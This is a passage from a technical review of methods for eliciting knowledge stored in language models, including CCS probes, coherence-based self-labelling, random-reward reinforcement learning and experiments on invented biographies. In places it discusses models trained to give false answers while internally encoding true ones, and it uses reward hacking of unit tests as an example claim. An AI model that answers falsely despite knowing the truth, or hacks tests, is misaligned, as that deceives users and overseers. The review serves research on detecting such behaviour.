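That still doesn't show that the probe found truth, because the test uses harmful and safe statements, and a feature such as disapproval would also reverse under negation. The separation is also modest. In the larger models, the median index was 0.41 across layers where the probe distinguished harmful from safe statements with at least 75 percent accuracy, compared with 0.5 for a probe that always answers 0.5.

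Other researchers have moved from probes to training a model on its own mutually coherent answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), this method scored 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA, compared with 63.0 percent for CCS. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) still includes CCS among the methods it studies.

### Directions that shift during a conversation

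A direction that tracks truth in one setting may not do so in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes with labels on Gemma 3 27B, using basic questions about science and about the model itself. They replayed conversations to the model and then applied the same probes.

In the simplest case, a user announces that it is "opposite day" and the conversation continues with a few reversed answers. The direction then classified true answers as false and false answers as true. It might have tracked only which answer the model was about to give, so Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probes on data that included opposite-day examples. The new direction had to identify true answers whether or not the prompt reversed the model's behaviour.

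The new direction also flipped in longer conversations, but only for questions on the topic under discussion. In one conversation, the assistant makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Afterwards, the probe still classified general science questions correctly, but its classifications of chakra questions were reversed. The model's own accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8 percent to 0, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

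CCS was less stable than the probes trained with labels. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90 percent of the general questions correctly without a conversation. After a conversation, many of these runs did worse than chance even on general questions.

The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the facts stored in them can't have changed either. Accuracy far below chance also means the vectors still separate true answers from false ones, because reversing the probe would make it accurate. The conversation instead changes how the direction relates to the truth. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the vectors reflect the role the model is playing. When they replayed an argument in which two copies of a model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories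 presented as fiction had much less effect.

They tested only a small number of conversations, and because they read the vectors after the answer, they can't show that this direction causes the answer. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change. But a probe's accuracy on short, isolated questions doesn't establish that its direction represents truth in every context.

### The lesson for contrastive tuning

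Contrastive tuning also minimizes a loss that contains no correct answers, so it too may learn whatever feature is prominent. But its loss is harder to minimize with an arbitrary feature. Suppose the model has to match the beginning of a sentence with the right ending among 200 equally similar candidates, which gives a loss of log 200, or 5.3. A feature that both halves of a sentence share, and that divides the candidates in half, reduces the loss only to log 100, or 4.6. The same kind of feature can reduce the CCS loss to zero.

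But a handful of such features would also be enough for contrastive tuning. Eight independent yes-or-no features have 256 possible combinations, more than the 200 candidates. They might include whether a text is about genes, concerns children, or reports an experiment. An encoder could use them to match most beginnings to their endings without linking any drug to the disease it treats.

A version of the banana test could show how much a tuned encoder relies on such matches. Researchers could add an unrelated disease to a query, as in "Entecavir, which does not treat migraine, may prevent ____". The right answer is still hepatitis B. If migraine moved above it in the ranking, the encoder would be responding more to the words in the query than to a stored fact about entecavir.

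## Training a model without correct answers

CCS does not change a model's weights, but since 2025 researchers have also retrained generative models without giving them correct answers. One method trains a model on labels the model chose itself, and another rewards its answers at random. Neither uses a contrastive loss, but both can raise test scores substantially. It is again unclear how much of the gain comes from knowledge already stored in the model.

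### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). They have a pre-trained model label a set of claims as true or false, then train it on those labels. The method searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. It scores a set of labelled claims D by

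U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, D₋ᵢ) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and D₋ᵢ is the rest of the set. To compute P, the model reads the other claims with their labels and assigns a probability to yᵢ. Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability. I(D) counts contradictions according to a rule they supply, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. α sets the balance between the terms and is usually 50.

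The full paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, illustrates the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | I(D) | U(D) |
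|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the top two rows are exact opposites, and neither set contains a contradiction. The CCS loss is the same for both sets, but ICM can distinguish them if the model's concept of "harmless" makes one set easier to predict than the other.

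Labeling everything true gets the best score in this example. The formula counts two contradictions, because it counts each pair in both orders, but the penalty is small compared with α. The researchers ran into the same problem in practice, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

The search starts with eight randomly labelled claims. At each step, the software picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability, and resolves any contradictions this creates. It keeps the new labels if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps them with probability exp(−d/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and declines. Labels that lower the score by 5 have a 61 percent chance of being kept at the first step and a 2 percent chance at the thousandth. This makes early mistakes easier to undo, and accuracy fell only moderately when the researchers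 made all the starting labels wrong.

They tested the method on three benchmarks. In GSM8K, the model judges solutions to school maths problems. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it chooses the more helpful and harmless of two responses. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and with 70 billion on the other two.

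| Benchmark | Before training | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |

The dataset labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA are correct answers. Each Alpaca label is a single crowdworker's opinion, but the test uses the majority opinion. This makes the Alpaca labels noisier, so ICM's lead there is less surprising.

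ICM also did well on a task that people find hard, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. It scored 79.7 percent, compared with 80.5 percent when correct labels were used and about 60 percent for human annotators.

Another experiment suggests that ICM's labels reflect concepts the model had already learned. The researchers made a second set of labels that was equally accurate but had randomly placed errors. Llama did worse with these labels as examples than with ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's understanding of the task better.

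Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the method should fail. They imagined someone who prefers poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one contains the word "sun". Asked only which poem was better, the model labelled the pairs no more accurately than chance. Llama can surely detect the word "sun", but nothing in its idea of a good poem favours that word. ICM can bring out a distinction only if the model already connects it with the question.

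### What simpler techniques achieve

Much of ICM's success may come from its simplest parts. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tests several of them separately on the same datasets.

The simplest technique puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. On Alpaca, one example brought Llama within a point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. Four raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K the technique reached about 61 percent, compared with 68 percent for correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so the examples must have helped in another way, perhaps by making the task and the form of the answer clear.

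A second technique takes the model's first guesses, removes contradictions, and trains on the result. This nearly matched training on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level reached with correct labels.

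Most of the simpler techniques did not improve when given the full Alpaca and GSM8K training sets, which are over ten times larger, and some fell to 50 or 55 percent. Training with correct labels improved by about 10 points. This would be expected if the simpler techniques mainly bring out an existing ability, while training with correct labels also adds new ability. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale.

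They also found that the test of ICM on TruthfulQA may leak correct answers. Its consistency rule requires two answers to the same question to share a label if both are correct or both are wrong. If every listed answer to a question is wrong, the search must label them all true or all false, so a model that recognises one as wrong will label the rest correctly too. The researchers need the answer key to apply this rule, so the labels are not fully unsupervised.

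Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original results with the published code, although the original researchers confirmed the settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have given a good result, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

### When truth is not the most prominent feature

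Most tests of such methods use convenient data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* makes the tests harder in three ways. It uses bootstrapping instead of ICM, because bootstrapping gives similar labels with much less compute, and also tests CCS and other probes. None of the methods it tests retrain the model.

One set of tests added a distracting feature. Most methods lost over 10 points when the prompt for a GSM8K problem mentioned that a professor agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most lost less than 5 points from extra punctuation and less than 2 from a change of tense.

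The distraction can also occur naturally. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speakers' political leanings better than they matched the facts. The exception was a method that combined many directions found by principal component analysis.

In a second set of tests, the training data contained mostly one kind of example. The task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The researchers measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one. Random guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

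An imbalance between right and wrong solutions in the training data did not always hurt CCS. On GSM8K, CCS worked at least as well when every solution was wrong as when half were right, but it did much worse when every solution was right.

The third set mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. The researchers measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths, which is 50 percent if the scores for both kinds of question have the same distribution. No unsupervised method reached 60 percent. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of these tests, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. They warn that such failures would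 go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods when they had no correct answers to check against.

Labels like these still come from something the model learned in pre-training. A method can therefore succeed at elicitation but bring out the wrong thing, such as political leaning instead of truth.

### Why coherent labels are often right

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why coherent answers tend to be accurate. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set. For two answers a₁ and a₂, it is

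χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁)

Anyone with the model can describe the answers in −χ bits, so coherent answers have short descriptions. Preferring short descriptions is a standard way to avoid overfitting when labels are scarce. Qiu and colleagues prove that the best worst-case guarantee on accuracy comes from measuring description length with a model as close as possible to the process that produces the true answers. In practice, that is a model pre-trained on a vast amount of text, so on this account the supervision took place during pre-training.

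ICM optimises a variant of this measure, mutual predictability, which conditions each label on all the others and can give a different result. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to two claims both being true and 0.1 to both being false. Under either labelling, each label determines the other, so mutual predictability is 0 for both labellings and ICM can't distinguish them. Coherence is higher for the more probable labelling, at −0.15 bits if both claims are labelled true and −3.32 bits if both are labelled false.

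The theory also implies that coherence is only as good as the model's expectations. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict the opinions of people from different countries. For Nigeria, one of the three countries with the worst results, four human labels raised accuracy by more than thirty points. Coherence scores fell with the human labels added, so the most coherent labelling was not the most accurate.

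### Random rewards

Random labels in a prompt can help a model without changing its weights. Random feedback can also help when it does change them.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem and software checks each against the correct one. A common method, GRPO, then compares the answers within the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

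Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. With random rewards, a coin toss determines each reward instead of the check.

Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model with random rewards can work surprisingly well. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

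One explanation is contamination: the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so in 3.8 percent. Random rewards might help the model recite answers it had memorised. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Shao and colleagues favour another explanation, based on a safeguard called clipping. GRPO stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by a set fraction, often 20 percent. A probability of 0.60 can rise by 0.12, but one of 0.05 can rise by only 0.01. Even with random rewards, this could reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it with maths.

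In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that this bias is too small to guide learning. Clipping makes a model's output more predictable, but they find that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also find gains in Llama models, so contamination in Qwen doesn't fully explain the gains.

Their explanation is that random rewards do less harm to a better model. If rewards are assigned by coin toss, a model that gets seven of eight answers right is rewarded for an average of 0.5 wrong answers, while a model that gets only one right is rewarded for 3.5.

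### Reachability

Mao and colleagues use random rewards as a probe. They ask what a model can come to do after further training, a property they call reachability. Let θ₀ be the model's starting weights, J a measure of performance, B a training budget and 𝔄 a set of permitted training procedures. Then

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup over A in 𝔄 of E[J(A_B(θ₀))]

A_B(θ₀) is the model that procedure A produces within the budget, E is the average over the randomness in training, and sup means the highest value that any permitted procedure can attain or approach. Subtracting J(θ₀) gives the possible improvement.

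Unlike usable information, reachability restricts training to a set of allowed procedures, 𝔄, so the choice of 𝔄 matters. If 𝔄 included training on the correct answers, a high score could mean only that the model had learned them during that training. Mao and colleagues therefore allow only procedures in which the training signals, the selection of results and the decision to stop are all independent of the answer key.

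They prove that random rewards meet the first of these conditions. Let Rₜ be the reward at step t, Cₜ whether the answer was correct, Xₜ the problem and Hₜ the training history. If Rₜ is a coin toss independent of everything else, then

I(Rₜ; Cₜ | Hₜ, Xₜ) = 0

so the reward carries no information about correctness. Replacing the answer key with any other key also leaves the whole course of training unchanged, on average over the random draws.

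To see why, imagine two runs with the same starting weights, problems and random draws but different answer keys. In the first step, the model writes the same answers in both runs and the coin tosses are the same, so both runs make the same update. They therefore start the second step with identical weights, and the same reasoning applies to every later step, so the answer key has no effect on either run.

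The theorem does not prove that the model could already do the task, because the model can still learn from the problems and its own attempts.

A run can change the model considerably even though the coin tosses favour no particular answer. Swapping heads and tails would reverse every advantage, so the raw updates average out to zero, but each run still moves the weights in some direction. Mao and colleagues show that the model and the prompts affect which directions are likely. As this suggests, results vary widely between runs.

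### The OLMo 2 checkpoints

Mao and colleagues applied this probe to OLMo 2 7B, a model whose developers released checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout its training. Pre-training used 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text. The next stage, mid-training, used a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused data.

The researchers trained each checkpoint for 500 steps on newly generated arithmetic problems. They did four runs with correct rewards and eight with random rewards, then tested each on 200 other problems. The table shows the average gains in percentage points.

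| Checkpoint | Starting accuracy (percent) | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 34 billion tokens | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pre-training, 462 billion | 3.5 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Pre-training, 839 billion | 3.5 | 27.6 | −0.5 |
| End of pre-training | 2.5 | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Mid-training, 5 billion more | 13.5 | 85.9 | 26.8 |
| Mid-training, 13 billion more | 19.0 | 80.4 | −11.8 |
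| Mid-training, 50 billion more | 20.5 | 78.9 | −6.7 |

The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both started at 3.5 percent, but the best run with correct rewards reached 8.5 percent from the first and 55 percent from the second. Between the two checkpoints, the model had changed in some way that was relevant to arithmetic but didn't show in its ordinary answers.

Mao and colleagues describe three stages of training. At first, neither correct nor random rewards help. Then correct rewards help, and in mid-training random rewards can also produce large gains, but inconsistently. At the first mid-training checkpoint, four of the eight runs with random rewards ended between 59 and 77.5 percent accuracy, while two ended below the starting accuracy. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at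 only three.

These results suggest that contamination isn't the full explanation, because the test problems were new. But mid-training included similar arithmetic problems, so the model had practised this kind of task. Clipping can't be the full explanation either, because in an earlier set of 55 runs, several runs with random rewards gained more than 10 points even though no token went beyond the clipping limits.

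The researchers also tested whether the quality of the rewarded answers explains the gains. They trained the last pre-training checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the pre-training checkpoint, the pre-training checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5. With answers written by the mid-training checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.

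The starting model thus seems to matter beyond the answers it writes, but the evidence is limited. Only one of six planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it measured the size of the changes in either direction rather than improvement.

### Knowledge or presentation

Training changed, among other things, how the model presented its answers. In mid-training, 15 of the 96 runs with random rewards ended at 50 percent or higher. The scoring software had accepted a correct number in several formats. When Mao and colleagues accepted only the format specified in the prompt, the best of these runs scored 43 percent, and eleven scored 0.

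The starting scores are also uncertain. Some checkpoints answered an arithmetic problem and then invented another, and the software could pick up a number from the invented problem. When the software ignored everything after the model began a new question, the last pre-training checkpoint started at 41.5 percent instead of 2.5 percent. The first mid-training checkpoint started at only 14.5 percent under the same rule, so the order of the two reversed.

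Results from prompts made of random tokens suggest the same conclusion. The researchers trained the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5 percent beforehand, on such prompts with random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5 percent, although the average fell to 17.5. When they used random tokens alone, every score stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The instruction specified the task and the form of the answer but contained no problem to solve.

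Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may only learn "a better decoding strategy", meaning a more reliable way of producing correct answers. They count this as a capability, but point out that knowledge should also lead to consistent answers when a question is reworded. In addition, their main task is arithmetic, which tests a skill more than the recall of stored facts. Another task, about invented people and cities, supplied the facts in the prompt.

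### Keeping the answers out

The same thought experiment works for contrastive tuning. Suppose someone shuffled MedLAMA's answer key before Meng and colleagues tuned BioBERT. With the same sentences, settings and random draws, tuning would produce the same encoder and only the final score would change, because the loss never uses the key.

Unlike a coin toss, the ending of a PubMed sentence is related to medicine. So although Contrastive-Probe meets the requirement that training must not depend on the answer key, its data may still contain a few of the answers.

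Information about the correct answers can also enter after training, when researchers choose which result to keep. Mao and colleagues show that choosing one of N finished models conveys at most log₂ N bits about the answer key, if the models contained no information about it beforehand. For eight runs, that is 3 bits. Even a few bits can make a large difference to accuracy. At the first mid-training checkpoint, the best of the eight random runs scored 77.5 percent, while the average was 40.3 percent. Choosing the sign of a CCS direction takes one bit, and the wrong choice turns 90 percent accuracy into 10 percent.

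The same applies to choosing when to stop training. Meng and colleagues had no validation set, and picking one of their six stopping points by its score would convey at most 2.6 bits of information about the correct answers. Even so, that choice could favour a point where the encoder happens to do well on MedLAMA.

Settings chosen in earlier experiments matter too. Mao and colleagues chose their learning rate after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, and they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't remove the influence of such earlier runs. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a safer practice for one of ICM's settings, α, which the researchers reduced when the search was too slow, without consulting any validation data.

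Researchers could fix the number of contrastive tuning steps in advance, or stop when the loss on a separate set of unlabelled sentences stops falling. They would then report the average over all runs, including the bad ones. If they also chose the settings using unlabelled data, they would use MedLAMA's answer key only to score BioBERT.

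## Tests on models whose stored facts are known

Nobody has a list of the facts that BioBERT stored during pre-training. When a tuned encoder ranks hepatitis B first for entecavir, researchers can't tell from the answer whether it reflects a stored fact or a lucky association, so they have to rule out shortcuts one at a time. The question is easier to settle when the experimenter decides what the model learns. If software randomly assigns a birthplace to each invented person, the person's name gives no clue to the city, so a model that names the right city more often than chance must have stored it. The experimenter can also leave some facts out of the training text to be sure that the model never learned them.

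### Invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people. Software gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a place of work determined by the employer. It then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with about 50 possible wordings for each sentence.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained small generative models from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. The fine-tuning could therefore teach a model how to answer, but not the answers in the test.

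With one biography per person, the models memorised the text. Given a biography up to the start of a fact, they predicted the next token correctly more than 99 percent of the time. Fine-tuning also taught them to answer nearly every question about the first half of the people. But they averaged only 9.7 percent on the second half, and more than half of that came from birth dates, which always followed directly after the name. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times did no better. Allen-Zhu and Li tried many settings of both full fine-tuning and a lighter kind that makes only small adjustments to the weights, but none worked.

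The wording of the biographies made the difference:

| Biographies of each person in pre-training | Accuracy on the second half (percent) |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7 |
| One, in random order | 4.4 |
| Five, in the standard order, each worded differently | 41 |
| Five, in random orders, with the same wording | 70 |
| Five, in random orders, each worded differently | 96.6 |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from a model's vectors at several points in a biography. With one biography per person, the employer classifier was right about 2 percent of the time before it reached the word just before the employer's name, and almost 100 percent of the time at that word. The model had tied the employer to all the text before it, roughly as if being born on October 2, 1996 and studying at MIT meant working for Meta. A question with only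 the person's name doesn't supply that text. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the vectors contained all six facts almost as soon as the name appeared.

How a model stores facts about one person can depend on its training text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people to the training data, then fine-tuned the model only on questions about these new people. Accuracy on questions about the original group rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although the text about that group had not changed. Adding general text instead did not have this effect.

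A failed elicitation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. These models could recite every biography, yet no amount of fine-tuning on questions brought the facts out. Success also depends on how the model stored the fact during pre-training, which the elicitation method can't control. If BioBERT memorised a single abstract about entecavir word for word, it may have no direct link between the names of the drug and the disease, and 200 steps of contrastive tuning would then have nothing to bring out. Facts that PubMed repeats in many wordings should be easier to elicit. Differences between models on MedLAMA could therefore reflect both which facts their training texts contained and how those texts phrased them.

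The results from masked models are less encouraging for BioBERT. Allen-Zhu and Li built a model similar to BERT and found that it could answer questions about birth dates and main subjects but did poorly on the rest. They explain that a masked model can often predict a hidden word from its neighbours, such as "Bellevue" from "WA", so training does little to link the city to the person. Medical names also tend to have several parts that predict one another. The model had to fill in blanks, which is harder than ranking whole names, but classifiers that read only the vector for the person's name had trouble with the same facts. They did not test contrastive tuning, which might do better.

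### Facts that a model holds but does not give

Researchers can't assign real facts to a model at random, but if its training text is public, they can check whether a fact appears there. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with the 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2. They searched the training text for names of people, things and concepts, and had another model write four-option questions from passages that mention them. For comparison, they wrote questions about events after OLMo 2's release, which the model could not have read about.

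The 7-billion version answered 70 to 76 percent of the seen questions correctly and about 33 percent of the unseen ones, where guessing would score 25 percent. The largest version scored 80 to 83 percent on seen questions and 44 percent on unseen ones. Part of this gap comes from how Ye and colleagues selected the unseen questions. To remove questions the models might already know, they dropped every one that any of the three versions answered correctly at least once in 11 open-ended attempts, which left the harder ones. They report that a gap remains without this filter, though its size varies.

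On seen questions about names that occur only once in the training text, the smallest model answered 54 percent correctly, but a linear classifier on its internal vectors scored 84 percent at telling correct from incorrect. For frequent names, the figures were 87 and 82 percent. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rare facts but fails to retrieve them. However, choosing among four answers is harder than judging whether something is correct, and they warn against comparing the absolute values. They rely instead on rankings across conditions, which support the same conclusion less directly.

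Calderon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a classifier. Gemini-3-Pro could reproduce 99.5 percent of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages in their original context, and 94.5 percent of those from obscure pages. Of the facts it could reproduce, it recalled 84.6 percent of those from popular pages and 63.3 percent of those from obscure ones. So for this model, popularity affects recall much more than it affects storage.

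Gekhman and colleagues avoid comparing scores from different tasks by using one definition of knowledge throughout. Take a question q, the set Ω of all pairs made of one right answer a and one plausible wrong answer ã, and a method S that scores answers. Knowledge of the fact is then

K = (1 / |Ω|) Σ [S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

where the bracket is 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. In full, the definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, though the experiments used one phrasing each. K is 1 when every right answer beats every wrong one, as it did when the classifier on internal vectors ranked the answers about the Volvo bus.

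By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its internal vectors gives a higher average K than every method that uses only its output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested about 1,700 questions on who married someone, who made a product, who wrote a book and which record label represents a musician. They collected wrong answers by sampling 1,000 answers per question from the model, so that the wrong answers were ones it could plausibly give. K was higher with the classifier for all three models and all four types of question, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B.

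Llama's gap was small because one output method, asking the model whether an answer was true, did much better than measuring the probability that the model would write that answer. The definition requires a comparison with every possible output method, but the experiments tried only three. A better prompt might therefore narrow the gap for Gemma too.

The classifier learned from about 2,000 other questions with known answers, which raises the same worry as prompts tuned on known facts. Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions:

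- They removed training questions that also appeared in the test, and any question whose text contained the whole answer.
- For marriages, they made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse.
- They trained mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one from the same model. Otherwise the classifier might have learned to detect whether the model knew the topic, not which answer was right.

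These precautions keep the test facts out of the classifier, but they don't keep out every regularity. For example, a large record label can be the right answer in both sets. The Volvo question passed the filter because the official answer is "Volvo Buses" and the question contains only "Volvo". A rule that ranks answers higher when they share a word with the question would have ordered all eight pairs correctly, as the classifier did.

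Hidden knowledge was also hard to use. The models' default answers were correct 21.2 percent of the time on average. Letting the classifier choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7 percent, and adding the correct answer whenever the samples lacked it raised accuracy to 32.0 percent. Contrastive-Probe's candidate set always contains the correct answer, but reinforcement learning has no such advantage. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), it improves recall by reinforcing correct answers that a model already produces occasionally, so it can't reinforce an answer the model never produces.

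### Models trained to answer falsely

Another way to know what facts a model has stored is to train it to answer correctly in one setting and incorrectly in another. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for instance, Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he accepts 22 + 59 = 91 and rejects 22 + 59 = 81.

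Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal vectors for Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured the AUROC, the share of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the probe scores the true one higher. They then worked out how much of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's answers and one trained on correct answers for Alice the new probe recovered:

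recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On average, the floor was an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe recovered 75 percent of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79, and 89 percent when it didn't also have to generalise from easy to hard questions. The vectors must therefore keep information about the right answer even when the model gives Bob's wrong one.

That probe learned from correct labels. CCS, which needs labels only to choose its sign, recovered 54 percent when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when trained on unlabelled questions from both characters. The mixed training set is more realistic, because in real use nobody could be sure which answers to trust.

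These experiments are less informative about factual recall than about skills such as arithmetic. On the questions about capitals and authors, the floor and ceiling were so close that the share of the gap recovered means little. On science questions, the probe that did best overall recovered 40 percent of the gap. The fine-tuning also taught each model correct answers for Alice, so some of what the probes found may come from fine-tuning rather than pre-training.

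### When a probe beats the model's own answers

A higher score from a probe than from a prompt does not necessarily mean that a model stores knowledge the prompt fails to elicit. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig et al., 2026) compared probes and prompts on two literary tasks. In one, a model had to find phrases in Saint Augustine's Latin sermons that are parallel in structure to a given phrase. In the other, it had to find stories that illustrate the same proverb. Scoring was by mean average precision, which is 1 when all the right passages rank above all the wrong ones.

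| Method | Parallel phrases | Parallel stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Prompting Llama 3.2 1B | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Prompting GPT-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Distance between passages alone | 0.98 | – |

With the small Llama model, the probe did better than the prompt on parallel phrases but not on stories. This could mean that prompting elicits all the model's stored knowledge about stories but not about parallel phrases, or the probe may have used traces of position in the vectors. Parallel phrases tend to be close together in a sermon, and a classifier given only the distance between two phrases did better than the probe. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove such clues, so the probe and the prompt had different information.

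The agreement on stories is not strong evidence either. When prompted, the Llama model ranked a right story above a wrong one 49 percent of the time, which is about chance. For phrases the figure was 47 percent. The prompt failed on both tasks, and the results differ only in how well the probe did.

A probe can predict what a model knows without access to that model. In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether statements from two databases were true. They ran the same statements through separate encoders and trained a linear layer to predict which statements each language model would judge correctly. Accuracy reached 91 percent for GPT-4o-mini on one database.

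That figure probably overstates the result. Three encoders all scored exactly 90.42 percent, which suggests that they predicted "known" for nearly every statement. Doing so doesn't raise the AUROC, and the best encoder still reached 0.86. On the second database, the AUROC was about as high for GPT-4o-mini but no more than 0.65 for GPT-4o.

For Llama 3.1 8B on the first database, the best outside encoder reached 0.81, while a classifier on Llama's own vectors reached 0.61. A separate encoder contains no record of what Llama stored. Its score may instead reflect which facts are well known or easy to confirm, and it may have learned from much of the same text as Llama. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge such confounding, including the possibility that the encoders were trained on text written by GPT models.

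So a classifier that predicts from a model's own vectors whether it will answer correctly may only be detecting which facts are famous. This is less of a problem for Gekhman and colleagues' ranking, because it compares answers to the same question. Running the same ranking on another model's vectors would be a useful control, but that model may have learned the same facts. A model that was certainly not trained on them would give a clearer comparison.

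### Trained facts against unseen facts

The same idea gives a direct test of contrastive tuning. Suppose researchers invent 2,000 drugs and randomly assign each one a disease that it prevents. They then continue BioBERT's pre-training on new text that mentions every drug equally often. For half of the drugs, the text includes the disease each one prevents, stated in several wordings. For the other half, it includes only details such as the manufacturer or tablet colour. All the names are then equally familiar to the model, but it could have learned only half of the tested facts.

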